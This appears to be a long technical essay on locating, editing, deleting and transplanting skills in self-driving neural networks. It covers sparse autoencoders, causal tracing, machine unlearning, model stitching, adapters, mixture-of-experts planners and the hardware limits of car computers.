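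The case for federated learning is strongest where recordings may not leave the country. A carmaker could then run a data centre in each country, train on local recordings, and exchange only weights. This would avoid the weak computers and slow connections of individual cars, but networks trained in countries with different roads would still drift apart. It would not guarantee privacy either. Cherukuri and colleagues cite work on defences against inference attacks, in which someone uses a network's updates to deduce facts about its training data. FLAD's vehicles also share more than weights, since they send the encoder's output to the roadside server.

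A company that uses federated averaging never sees the cars' recordings, so it loses much of its ability to investigate faults. If a new release brakes for shadows, engineers who trained it centrally can search the data for the cause, correct the labels and train again, but with federated averaging they have only the weights. A single hacked car could also send in harmful weights on purpose.

Recordings are also more reusable than weight updates, which are useful only to the network they came from. The same archive of recordings can train next year's network, even if it has a different design, and can train networks for two generations of car computer.

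## Where in a driving network is a particular skill stored?

In a driving network, the skill of stopping at a stop sign is spread across many layers. Weights in many successive layers help to detect the sign, weights in later layers turn the detection into braking, and most of these weights also serve other purposes. Engineers therefore cannot search a weight file for stop signs as they can search an archive of recordings. The rule-based car Junior, by contrast, had a state called STOP_SIGN_WAIT, which a programmer could open and read. Researchers usually look for a neural network's skills in its activity, meaning the values its units take while it runs. They call a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a red light ahead, a feature.

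### Three features on two units

The search would be easy if each feature had its own unit. Some units in image networks come close, such as those that respond only to curves, but many respond to several unrelated things. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so the features share units. Researchers had speculated about this before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks and showed when it occurs.

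Suppose a layer has two units, which can take negative values, and stores three features. Each feature is a direction, written as a pair of unit values:

- stop sign: (1, 0)
- red light: (−0.5, 0.87)
- pedestrian: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two unit values by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the products. When a red light is in view, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87, so the reading for "red light" is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The readings for the other two features are each −0.5, which a ReLU unit turns into zero.

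| In view | Unit values | Readings: stop sign, red light, pedestrian | Readings with the first unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Red light | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| Stop sign and pedestrian | 0.5, −0.87 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first unit has its highest value for stop signs, so an engineer who watched only that unit might take it for the stop-sign unit. Switching it off erases the stop-sign reading, but also cuts the readings for red lights and pedestrians to 75 percent. Switching off the second unit leaves the stop-sign reading unchanged, but red lights and pedestrians then produce identical unit values, so the next layer can no longer distinguish them.

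The last two rows of the table show the drawback of sharing, which researchers call interference. When a stop sign and a pedestrian appear together, each reading drops to half, and when all three objects appear, the readings fall to zero. Interference matters little if the objects are rare. If each appears independently in 1 percent of moments, two or more appear together in only 0.03 percent. But if each appears half the time, two or more appear together half the time, and sharing would do more harm than good.

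Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two units and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Their experiments also produced triangles like the one above. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

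According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions with other features, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. These considerations conflict when a feature is both rare and safety-critical, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Training reduces interference between features where that lowers the loss, which is not necessarily where a mistake would be most dangerous.

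### Saliency maps and linear probes

The oldest of the common tools is the saliency map, a picture that marks the pixels where a slight change would most affect the network's output. The computer calculates each pixel's effect with the same method that training uses for weights. If the braking command depends most strongly on the pixels of a stop sign, the map highlights those pixels.

Such a map is evidence that the output was sensitive to those pixels at that moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not show how the network represents the sign or what later layers do with it. The survey also notes that different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same decision, and that some maps hardly depend on the network's weights.

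A sensitivity map can miss the cause of a decision. Suppose a planner brakes at min(4, 8s) m/s², where s is how strongly it detects a stop sign. At s = 1 the car brakes at its limit of 4 m/s², and a slightly lower s would not change the braking, so the map would show no sensitivity to the sign even though the sign made the car brake.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, add some difficulties typical of driving. Several things usually influence a decision at once, but the map tends to show only the most prominent. Lighting and weather have no specific location in the image. One planner they studied rates how well a path complies with traffic lights and gives the top rating when there is no traffic light, so the map has nothing to highlight. Sensitivity measurements can still be useful. In the iPad planner, they found no measurable sensitivity to the rear camera, and removing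 that camera's image did not change the internal features they were monitoring.

A linear probe looks inside the network. Researchers record a layer's unit values h for thousands of moments, label each moment by whether a stop sign was in view, and train a simple formula to predict the label:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. This training changes only w and b and leaves the driving network as it is. In the two-unit example, a probe that outputs "stop sign" whenever the first unit's value is above 0.25 is right in every row except the last.

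If a probe works on new recordings, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the planner may not use it. For example, a layer could carry information about the weather that no later layer uses. A probe can also succeed by accident, for instance by recognising the few streets where the stop signs in the dataset stand. To guard against this, Motzkus and Bernhard tested their probes on entire drives that they had kept out of training, and marked a result down if a probe could identify which drive a scene came from. Probes are also limited to finding what somebody has thought to look for and labelled.

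### Splitting activity with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activity of one layer from a few features at a time. With x for the layer's values, the common "TopK" version computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc·x)), x̂ = W_dec·z

The list z holds the strength of each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec to make the rebuilt values x̂ as close as possible to x. Each column of W_dec is then the direction of one feature. Other versions replace the fixed limit k with a penalty on the total of z, which is added to the loss.

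For the two-unit layer, an autoencoder with three features and k = 1 can find the three directions in the example and rebuild the first three rows of the table exactly. It returns numbered features without names, so researchers look at the scenes in which feature 2 is strongest, see red lights, and call it "red light". That name is a hypothesis, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to general vision networks, treats features as hypotheses that need controlled experiments.

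A good reconstruction shows that the features are one workable description of the layer's activity, but other descriptions may work as well. A larger autoencoder with k = 1 could also rebuild the table's fourth row exactly by adding a fourth feature, in the direction (0.5, −0.87), that means "stop sign and pedestrian together". The stop-sign feature would then be inactive in that row, even though a stop sign is in view. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault, feature absorption, in autoencoders for language models. For example, a feature for words that start with S fails to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word responds instead. An inspector who relied on the general feature would get false negatives.

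### Changing a feature and rerunning the planner

Intervention is the only one of these tools that tests cause and effect. Researchers can edit the picture, for instance by turning a green light red, and see which features change. They can also steer the network, which means leaving the picture alone, raising or lowering one feature, converting the features back into unit values, and running the remaining layers on the result. If the car brakes harder after someone raises feature 2 and changes nothing else, feature 2 influences braking in that scene.

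To justify the name "stop sign", a feature should pass three tests that Barez and colleagues recommend:

- Necessity: the car no longer responds to stop signs when the feature is off.
- Sufficiency: the car stops when only this feature is turned on.
- Specificity: changing the feature affects the response to stop signs and little else.

A feature can fail the first test and still matter, because another feature may do the same job. Passing all three tests in a hundred scenes is strong evidence for those scenes, but the feature may have a different effect on another road. A feature that passes would be a candidate for someone trying to delete or move a skill.

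### A single-camera planner and its route features

Two studies applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models in 2026. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), a group at Purdue University built a small planner. The planner receives one picture from the front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It computes a starting list of 384 numbers from the motion and the instruction alone. Four transformer blocks then add information from the picture to this list. Finally, the planner proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, scores them and picks the best.

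The researchers trained the planner on 250,000 samples from a collection of unusual driving situations that Waymo published. Its chosen paths were on average 1.40 metres from the driven ones, slightly closer than those of three comparison models. The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the list after each block. Each autoencoder had 384 features, at most 24 of which could be active at once. This was no more than the number of units in the layer, so the autoencoder could not have separated a larger number of features in superposition.

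The researchers linked features of the last block that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four groups with 161 features in total. One group was most active in slow driving straight ahead, one in fast driving straight ahead, and the other two in left and right turns. When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active group, the group's usual route matched the instruction in 98.3 percent of cases.

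But the route instruction was one of the planner's inputs, and the 384 numbers start from it, so it was expected to be there. The result is still a good check of the method, because it shows that the instruction survives four transformer blocks and that the autoencoder can separate it from other information. The many easy scenes also raise the average accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8 percent for straight driving, 92.9 percent for left turns and 86.4 percent for right turns. Together with the average, these figures imply that 78 to 89 percent of the scenes were straight driving.

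To measure how much the features' activity depends on the picture, the researchers ran 9,000 pictures through the planner, each with three route instructions and two motion histories. The picture, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for 33 percent of the variation in the features' activity. The remaining 67 percent depended only on the instruction and the motion history.

For a more direct test, the group used an image editor to change the pictures and kept the other inputs fixed. This produced 615 edited pictures, including 193 in which a green light became red and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, the red light strongly changed a handful of features and replaced a path straight ahead with a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path. Some edits failed. In one, the editor also deleted some parked cars, and in another, a clearly visible stop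 sign hardly changed the path.

Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether a feature's response to an edited picture predicts its effect on braking. If a feature grows when a light turns red and helps the car to stop, raising it by hand should increase braking. The effect had the expected sign in 61 percent of the interventions, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was r = 0.172, so the response explains about 3 percent of the variance in the braking effect.

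Some single features worked much better. Raising feature 137 consistently increased braking in every scene tested and had fairly little effect on the other quantities the researchers measured. This feature belongs to the group that is most active during fast driving straight ahead, so an engineer who named features only by those scenes would not have looked there for one that increases braking.

The group trained a small extra network that uses the features to correct the planner's path scores. It reduced the average error of the chosen paths by 3.44 percent. When the same network received the raw 384 numbers instead, it reduced the error by 2.74 percent, or 80 percent as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from feeding information the planner already had into the scoring step again, and only a small part came from the autoencoder.

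All these tests were open-loop, so it is unknown whether raising feature 137 would bring a car to a smooth stop or make it brake repeatedly.

### Suppressing three features before the trajectory scorer

Motzkus and Bernhard worked mainly with GTRS, a published planner that rates many candidate paths. GTRS has separate outputs for qualities such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. They inserted an autoencoder just before these outputs, where the planner combines its information about each path. The version they chose had 256 features, with up to 64 active at once.

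They searched for influential features in three steps:

1. For every feature and every output f, the program estimates the influence as ∂f/∂z_i · (z_i − z̄_i), where z_i is the feature's strength and z̄_i its average over the dataset. This is fast but approximate.
2. For the strongest candidates, the program sets each feature to its average, recalculates the output and measures the actual change.
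3. It discards every link that is much weaker than the strongest one for the same output.

The search showed that features for a car ahead influence all the outputs, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers suspect that the planner learned to treat a car standing close ahead as evidence of a junction or a red light, because they often appear together in the recordings. If they are right, part of this planner's behaviour at traffic lights is stored in features for vehicles, where someone looking for "traffic light" would not expect it.

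Feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs, and two other features were closely correlated with it. The researchers set all three to zero in every scene and evaluated the resulting paths on NAVSIM, a benchmark that is based on recorded drives and has a maximum score of 1.

| Measure | Autoencoder unchanged | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
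| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner drove more cautiously and made less progress. Its overall score also exceeded that of the original planner without an autoencoder, which scored 0.524. This is a large effect for three of 256 features, and it is much stronger evidence of influence than a saliency map or probe could provide.

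The improvement is weaker evidence that the researchers had located a particular fault. They don't say what the three suppressed features represent, and they report no test of suppressing three others. That comparison is needed because a larger autoencoder, with 1,024 features, also beat the original planner, scoring 0.552 with nothing suppressed. An inexact copy of the layer's activity can therefore raise the score by itself. The paper describes the improvement as closed-loop, but its introduction counts NAVSIM among the open-loop benchmarks.

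### Training the same autoencoder twice

Neither driving study reports retraining its autoencoder from different random starting weights. Experiments on language models suggest that this could change the features considerably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only 30 percent of the features appeared in every run they compared. TopK autoencoders, the type both driving studies use, were more sensitive to the starting weights than an older type.

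*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a later study by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), reports more reassuring results from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a small and older language model. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. The features that recurred in nearly every run carried most of the information GPT-2 needed for its predictions. Removing the unstable features did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the layer's activity from run to run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region in different ways.

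This would be encouraging for an engineer who wants to find a common skill, such as following the car ahead, but less so for one concerned with rare hazards. The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and mostly responded to things like word fragments and punctuation. Losing such a feature hardly affects the average error. Losing a feature for an overturned lorry would also hardly change a driving network's average error, even though the car might one day need that feature.

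A feature can also look meaningful without being one the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, stored on 100 units. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in this activity, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

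The same researchers then applied autoencoders to real language models, but fixed some of the autoencoders' weights at random values or kept them close to random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on how easily people or programs can describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), and just as well on a test of editing a model's behaviour through its features (0.73 against 0.72). So even if a feature is understandable and steering it changes the output, that does not prove the autoencoder has found the network's own building blocks. The two driving studies would be more convincing if their groups, names and steering effects were clearly better than those from a similar random control.

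### Missing features and features in two networks

The features in the driving studies are also incomplete. The autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard inserted into GTRS reproduced 99.5 percent of the variation in the layer's activity, but the planner's score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 when it used the reproduction. The missing half percent evidently contained something that affects the choice of path. In the Purdue planner, 44 of the 384 features were never active in any test scene, and the researchers excluded another 82 when forming groups, nearly all because they were active too rarely.

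Both studies also examine only a late part of the network. Features there can show that the planner received information about the stop sign and responded to it, but the weights that detect the sign are in earlier layers. To locate the whole skill, researchers would have to trace it through every layer, from the image to the planned path.

Neither study has matched features between two driving networks, as a transfer between them would require. Motzkus and Bernhard applied their method to both GTRS and iPad but did not test whether a feature in one has a counterpart in the other. For language models, researchers have begun to look for shared features with crosscoders, which Barez and colleagues describe as autoencoders that use one common list of features to rebuild activity from several places at once. A crosscoder for two driving networks would need the activity of both in the same situations.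 If the cars have different cameras, someone would first have to record the same drives with both sets of cameras.

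## Can one skill be taken out, moved or deleted?

Finding the features behind a skill does not yet give an engineer a way to alter it. For example, an engineer may want to change how a network handles roundabouts, delete the ability, or move it to another network. To handle a roundabout, the car has to recognise it, give way to the cars already on it, judge a gap, follow the curve and leave at the right exit.

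| Operation | Example | It has succeeded if |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The car enters on a four-second gap instead of waiting for six seconds | it does so at every roundabout and drives as before everywhere else |
| Deletion | The car loses the ability to drive through roundabouts | the ability is absent in all conditions and does not return after a little further training |
| Transplantation | A network trained in a region without roundabouts receives the ability | it handles roundabouts and keeps its own skills |

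Training a network to behave differently can look like deleting a skill. If engineers train it to stop before every roundabout, it no longer drives through any, but most of the weights that detect roundabouts and judge gaps may remain.

### Locating a fact and then editing it

The obvious way to change a behaviour is to find the weights that store it and edit those. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They located each fact by a method known as Causal Tracing:

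1. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and note the probability of the right answer. In their example, "Seattle" gets 0.923.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. They keep the noise but restore the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers to 0.462, half of the loss, the tracing effect of those layers is 0.5.

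The researchers then replaced each fact with a false one, for instance by changing the location of a university in Madrid to Sweden. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one layer. They tried nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

In most layers, the success of an edit was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the tracing effect, although the two should rise together if locating a fact helps with editing it. In layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

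Those two percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME scored above 96 percent on average in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The tests with other editing methods are more informative. Across four methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variance, and adding tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

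Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers because a transformer builds its answer gradually over many layers. If so, tracing shows where the information passes through, which may not be the best place to intervene. They still consider tracing useful because it helped show which word in the prompt an edit should target. They warn that the result covers simple facts in short English prompts and may not hold for larger models.

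This is an old result from an old model, but a later driving experiment found something similar. In the Purdue planner, a feature's response to an edited picture poorly predicted its effect on braking. That experiment changed the planner's internal activity rather than its weights, so it doesn't replicate the earlier result.

ROME would be of little use for the roundabout, because it swaps one object for another in a statement, and waiting for a gap has no such object. The tests used to judge edits are more useful here. Hase and colleagues checked whether an edit still worked when they reworded the prompt, and whether it wrongly changed related facts. Engineers changing the four-second gap would likewise test the car at roundabouts of other sizes and in rain, then check that the gap it requires at T-junctions and motorway slip roads had not changed. To make the change, it is more practical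 to fine-tune the network on recordings with shorter gaps, mixed with old recordings to limit forgetting.

### Deleting what the recordings taught

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained network. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing unlearning methods, describes the purpose as complying with requests to remove data. For example, a customer might withdraw permission to use a recording made at a roundabout.

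The reference standard is a network trained from the start without the unwanted examples, because nothing from them can have entered its weights. Training involves random numbers, so even two such networks differ, and nobody can demand that the unlearned network match one particular set of weights. Exact unlearning instead requires that the two procedures be statistically indistinguishable. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, usually in this form:

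Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

U is the network after unlearning, R is the retrained network, and S is any set of possible networks. The same must hold with U and R swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any outcome can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely under one procedure than under the other.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that retraining for every request is often too expensive. One way to reduce the retraining is SISA, which *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025) describes. Developers divide the training data into slices, train a separate network on each, and combine the networks' outputs. If a customer withdraws one recording, developers retrain only the network whose slice contained it. With ten equal slices, this takes about a tenth of the work of retraining every network.

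SISA works much better for deleting single recordings than for deleting skills. Roundabouts probably occur in all ten slices, so removing them would mean retraining all ten networks. The car would also have to run all ten networks for each decision, and averaging their planned paths could again steer it into an obstacle.

Even if a network perfectly unlearns the recordings, it may keep the skill. A network that has never trained on roundabouts may still get through one, because it has learned elsewhere to give way, judge gaps and follow curves. The unlearning would still count as successful by the reference standard, but a regulator who wanted the ability removed would disagree.

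Conversely, a network can seem to have forgotten something while the knowledge remains in its weights. *The Unseen Threat* examines this residual knowledge, which slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples can reveal. In a car, this could mean that the network fails on the roundabout recordings used in the test but handles the same roundabout in different light.

Further training can also reveal that part of a deleted skill remains. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight u to detect a roundabout, then by a weight v to turn the detection into the right response. It works when u · v = 1. An engineer tries to delete the skill by setting v to zero but leaves u at 1. If the network is then retrained on roundabouts, with a squared-error loss of ½(1 − uv)² and a learning rate of 0.1, it regains 90 percent of the response in 15 steps. A network that starts with both weights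 at 0.01 needs about 60 steps, because it has to learn the detection as well.

This suggests that engineers could test a car by training the unlearned network and a reference network on the same few roundabout recordings and comparing how quickly each learns. If the unlearned network learns much faster, the deletion was only partial. The test matters because fleet operators keep training their networks, and a later update that contains roundabouts could unintentionally restore the ability.

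There seem to be few studies of unlearning in networks that steer cars or robots. *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* comes from a neighbouring field and deals with models that estimate and forecast traffic. It describes existing unlearning methods as unsuitable for direct use even there, because most of them assume learning tasks without constraints.

For many safety purposes, a carmaker can block a skill instead of deleting it. For example, it can add code that hands control to the driver before any roundabout on the map, much as Tesla disabled its rolling stop by switching off a function. The skill stays in the weights, but the car doesn't use it as long as the map is right and the code works.

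### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Transplanting a skill into another network adds a difficulty, because each layer's weights have adapted to how the previous layer encodes its values, and the other network encodes them differently.

Suppose the first unit of a layer in network A holds the distance to the nearest car on the roundabout in metres, and the second holds that car's speed in metres per second. For a car 20 metres away at 8 m/s, which will arrive in 2.5 seconds, the values are 20 and 8. The later layers of network B take the speed from the first unit and half the distance from the second. If an engineer feeds them A's values directly, they treat the car as 16 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, so it would arrive in 0.8 seconds. A small connecting layer that swaps the two values and halves the distance would fix this, because B would then receive 8 and 10.

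Real layers rarely store quantities so neatly, so researchers train the connecting layer. This is model stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) defines the combined network in essentially this way:

h(x) = g_later(T(f_early(x)))

Here f_early is the front part of the first network, g_later is the back part of the second, and T is the stitching layer. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers typically freeze both networks and train only T, using either the correct answers or the second network's outputs as the target. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes this from direct matching, in which T learns to reproduce the values the second network would have had at the point where T joins it. The usual score is the combined network's accuracy relative to the second network's.

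A high score shows that the back part can do its task with what the front part and T supply. Researchers have often taken it as evidence that the two networks represent similar information, but later results have undermined this reading. *Model Stitching* (2023) successfully connected each layer to all the proportionally earlier layers of the other network, although the experimenters had expected at most a couple of nearby layers to fit. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) successfully stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks, on different types of data, into image classifiers, and found that even random noise worked if it came in clusters.

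If the noise forms one cluster for each kind of picture, T only has to move each cluster to where the back part recognises that kind. The answers then come out right, even though the noise contains no information about what a picture looks like. Similarly, a stitching layer trained on roundabout recordings could itself learn part of the right behaviour, and engineers would wrongly conclude that they had transplanted it from network A.

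*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts this criticism and attributes the failure to what each network ignores, which ordinary stitching does not test. For example, one driving network might recognise a roundabout by its central island and another by its sign. A network stitched from the two could score well on recordings that show both the island and the sign, but fail where the sign is missing.

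Stitching also moves far more than one skill, because it replaces everything in B's front part with everything in A's. If B has never learned to give way on a roundabout, adding A's front part will not give it that skill, even if the combined network detects roundabouts better. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which only choose among fixed answers, so we can infer little from it about planners whose small errors accumulate as the car moves.

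### Adapters that engineers can unplug

Since skills are so hard to separate afterwards, some developers try to keep them apart from the start. One way is to leave the trained network alone and store each new skill in a small set of additional weights. The most common type is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation. Where the original layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer computes

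y = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands them back to full size, and α sets the strength of the addition. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. Training changes only A and B, which together have 16,000 weights when r = 8, or 1.6 percent as many.

A carmaker could keep one adapter for Lisbon and another for a delivery van. Removing an adapter restores the original network exactly, which is not guaranteed with unlearning or with fine-tuning all the weights. Adapters are also small enough to send easily. The six-way adapter set that Tang and colleagues added to their merged driving model has 19.8 million weights, or about 40 megabytes at two bytes each, while the model is about 4 gigabytes.

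An adapter is stored separately, but its effects are not necessarily limited to one skill. Tang and colleagues used LoRA for the fine-tuning that lowered their model's performance on unusual objects by 18 percentage points. The adapter was small, but it acted on every picture, including those with a ladder in the road. A roundabout adapter could also alter behaviour at ordinary junctions unless something switches it off there. Two adapters that are active together can interfere with each other, because each is a kind of task vector and their changes to the weights are added together.

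In Tang and colleagues' six-way set, a component called a router weights the adapters. It was trained with the help of labels that divide driving into routine driving, manoeuvres such as turns, and reactions such as braking or swerving. No labels are available on the road, so the router then uses only the network's internal values.

Averaged over four training runs, this mixture answered 59.7 percent of the unusual-object questions correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for a single adapter with the same number of weights. In a separate comparison, removing the influence of the labels lowered accuracy from 60.1 to 55.3 percent. Both tests used the half of the pictures that kept the surrounding traffic. Dividing the work between adapters therefore helped, and it depended on people defining the divisions. But the same adapters are blended differently for each situation, so no adapter contains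 only the reactions or only the manoeuvres.

An adapter is also tied to its base network. It works the same way in another car with the same base weights. In a separately trained network, its matrices would receive values that encode information differently, as in the stitching example. Even when a company releases a new version of its own network, every adapter may need to be retrained.

### Experts for merging, overtaking and braking

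A mixture of experts builds the separation into the network. It replaces some layers with several alternatives, called experts, and a router chooses which ones to run for each input. *DriveMoE* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a driving model and trains the router with skill labels written by people. Six of the experts correspond to merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way, traffic signs and leaving a parking space, and another is always active. A second router selects the most useful extra camera view.

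In the first stage of training, the labels determine which experts run while the router learns to predict the labels. In the second stage, the router selects the experts. The team tested the trained model in closed loop on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive.

| Version | Driving score | Routes completed without violations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without experts | 55.85 | 30.00% |
| Camera selection only | 67.31 | 40.56% |
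| Six skill experts, no skill labels | 70.38 | 45.00% |
| Six skill experts, with labels | 74.22 | 48.64% |
| 13 experts, with labels | 70.88 | 44.50% |
| 44 experts, one per scenario | 68.22 | 43.18% |

The skill experts added about 7 points to the driving score, and the labels account for more than half of that. All five skills improved over the baseline, and emergency braking rose from 45 to 65 percent. (The text gives the overall gain in driving score as 22.8 percent, but the figures in the table work out to 33 percent.) The ride became less smooth, as the comfort score fell from 35.70 to 15.31.

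Dividing the skills more finely did not help. With a separate expert for each of the 44 scenarios, the driving score was less than a point higher than with no action experts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an uneven workload among the experts. This suggests that an expert for roundabouts alone would be hard to train, since such a narrow skill has few training examples.

Several details suggest that the experts are not independent, and better driving does not prove that they are. The router's choice matched the skill label in only 65.4 percent of cases. According to the supplement to *DriveMoE* (2026), the three highest-ranked experts run together, so the one for overtaking also shapes behaviour in other situations. The skill labels also overlap, with eight of the 16 merging scenarios listed under traffic signs too, including turns at junctions without signals. No scenario name includes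 a roundabout, and driving through one would involve at least merging, giving way and reading signs.

A direct test would be to switch off one expert and measure all five skills again. If overtaking collapsed and the other four stayed the same, engineers could treat that expert as a removable part. Yang and colleagues removed all the action experts together but report no test of removing just one or moving one to another network.

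Other designs from 2026 also divide up the planner. *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mixture of planners within one driving model. *AgentMoT* (2026) has separate experts for acting, predicting the scene and reasoning about the task, with three selectable pathways through them. As in related models, its experts have their own weights but exchange internal values through shared attention layers. Each expert therefore adapts to the others during training, and one moved to a different model would probably need a stitching layer or further training before it could drive.

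## What is lost when the receiving car has a weaker computer?

Copying a whole network is easier than moving one skill, because nobody has to find the skill first. But the receiving car must run the copy fast enough to drive. About four million Tesla cars have a computer called Hardware 3, which the company sold from 2019 to 2023. This computer cannot run the full version of Tesla's newer driving networks, so Tesla had to train a smaller network to pass the newer behaviour on to these cars.

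### Four limits of a car's computer

The receiving car can run a network only if its memory can hold the weights, the camera pictures, the values that pass between layers and the car's other programs.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a computer can move between its memory and its processor. The weights normally sit in separate memory chips, and the processor has to fetch them again each time it runs the network. If it reads every weight once per pass, then

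largest network (GB) = bandwidth (GB/s) / passes per second

At 25 passes a second, a computer with a memory bandwidth of 50 GB/s can read 2 GB of weights per pass, and one with 400 GB/s can read 16 GB. With more memory, the slower computer could store the 16 GB network but would run it only about three times a second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 6.4 metres between plans instead of 0.8.

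Storage on the processor chip eases this limit, because the computer can keep some weights there and reuse them without fetching them from external memory each time. Each of the two neural-network accelerators on a Hardware 3 chip has 32 megabytes of it. According to VentureBeat, an accelerator can process up to a terabyte of data per second, about 15 times what the chip's external memory can deliver. AutoE2E's planner, with 0.84 million weights, would fit easily at one byte per weight. A 2 GB network would benefit little, because the accelerators' combined 64 megabytes could hold only about 3% of it.

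Arithmetic speed becomes the limit when the computer uses each weight many times after fetching it. A convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights all over a picture, so the computer can fetch a weight once and use it at a million positions. Suppose a network has two billion one-byte weights and uses each once per pass, for one multiplication and one addition. At 25 passes a second, it needs 0.1 trillion operations a second. A Hardware 3 chip can do about 74 trillion, so its arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time while it fetched weights. If the network used each weight 1,000 times per fetch, it would need 100 trillion operations a second, more than the chip can do.

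Tesla designed Hardware 3 for convolutional networks. In a 2019 presentation of the chip, its engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues used a convolutional network as their example and listed avoiding reads from external memory as a design goal. Newer networks often contain autoregressive transformers, which produce their output in steps and use each step's result in the next. If such a network needs ten steps per plan and fetches all its weights at every step, the 2 GB ceiling falls to 0.2 GB.

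Heat and power limit what a car's computer can do, since each calculation and each transfer from memory uses electricity and produces heat. Tesla wanted Hardware 3 to fit into existing cars, where the computer sits between the glovebox and the firewall. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says that heat is difficult to manage there and that the computer uses 72 watts, within Tesla's target of 100. In *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, Patel and Kostovic (2023) calculated from the voltage and current on the label of its successor, Hardware 4, that it is rated for up to 160 watts.

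### Quantisation: storing weights less precisely

The simplest way to shrink a network is to use fewer bits for each weight, which is called quantisation. The program picks a step size s, divides each weight by it, rounds to a whole number q and stores only q. When the network runs, it uses the rebuilt weight ŵ:

q = round(w / s), ŵ = s · q

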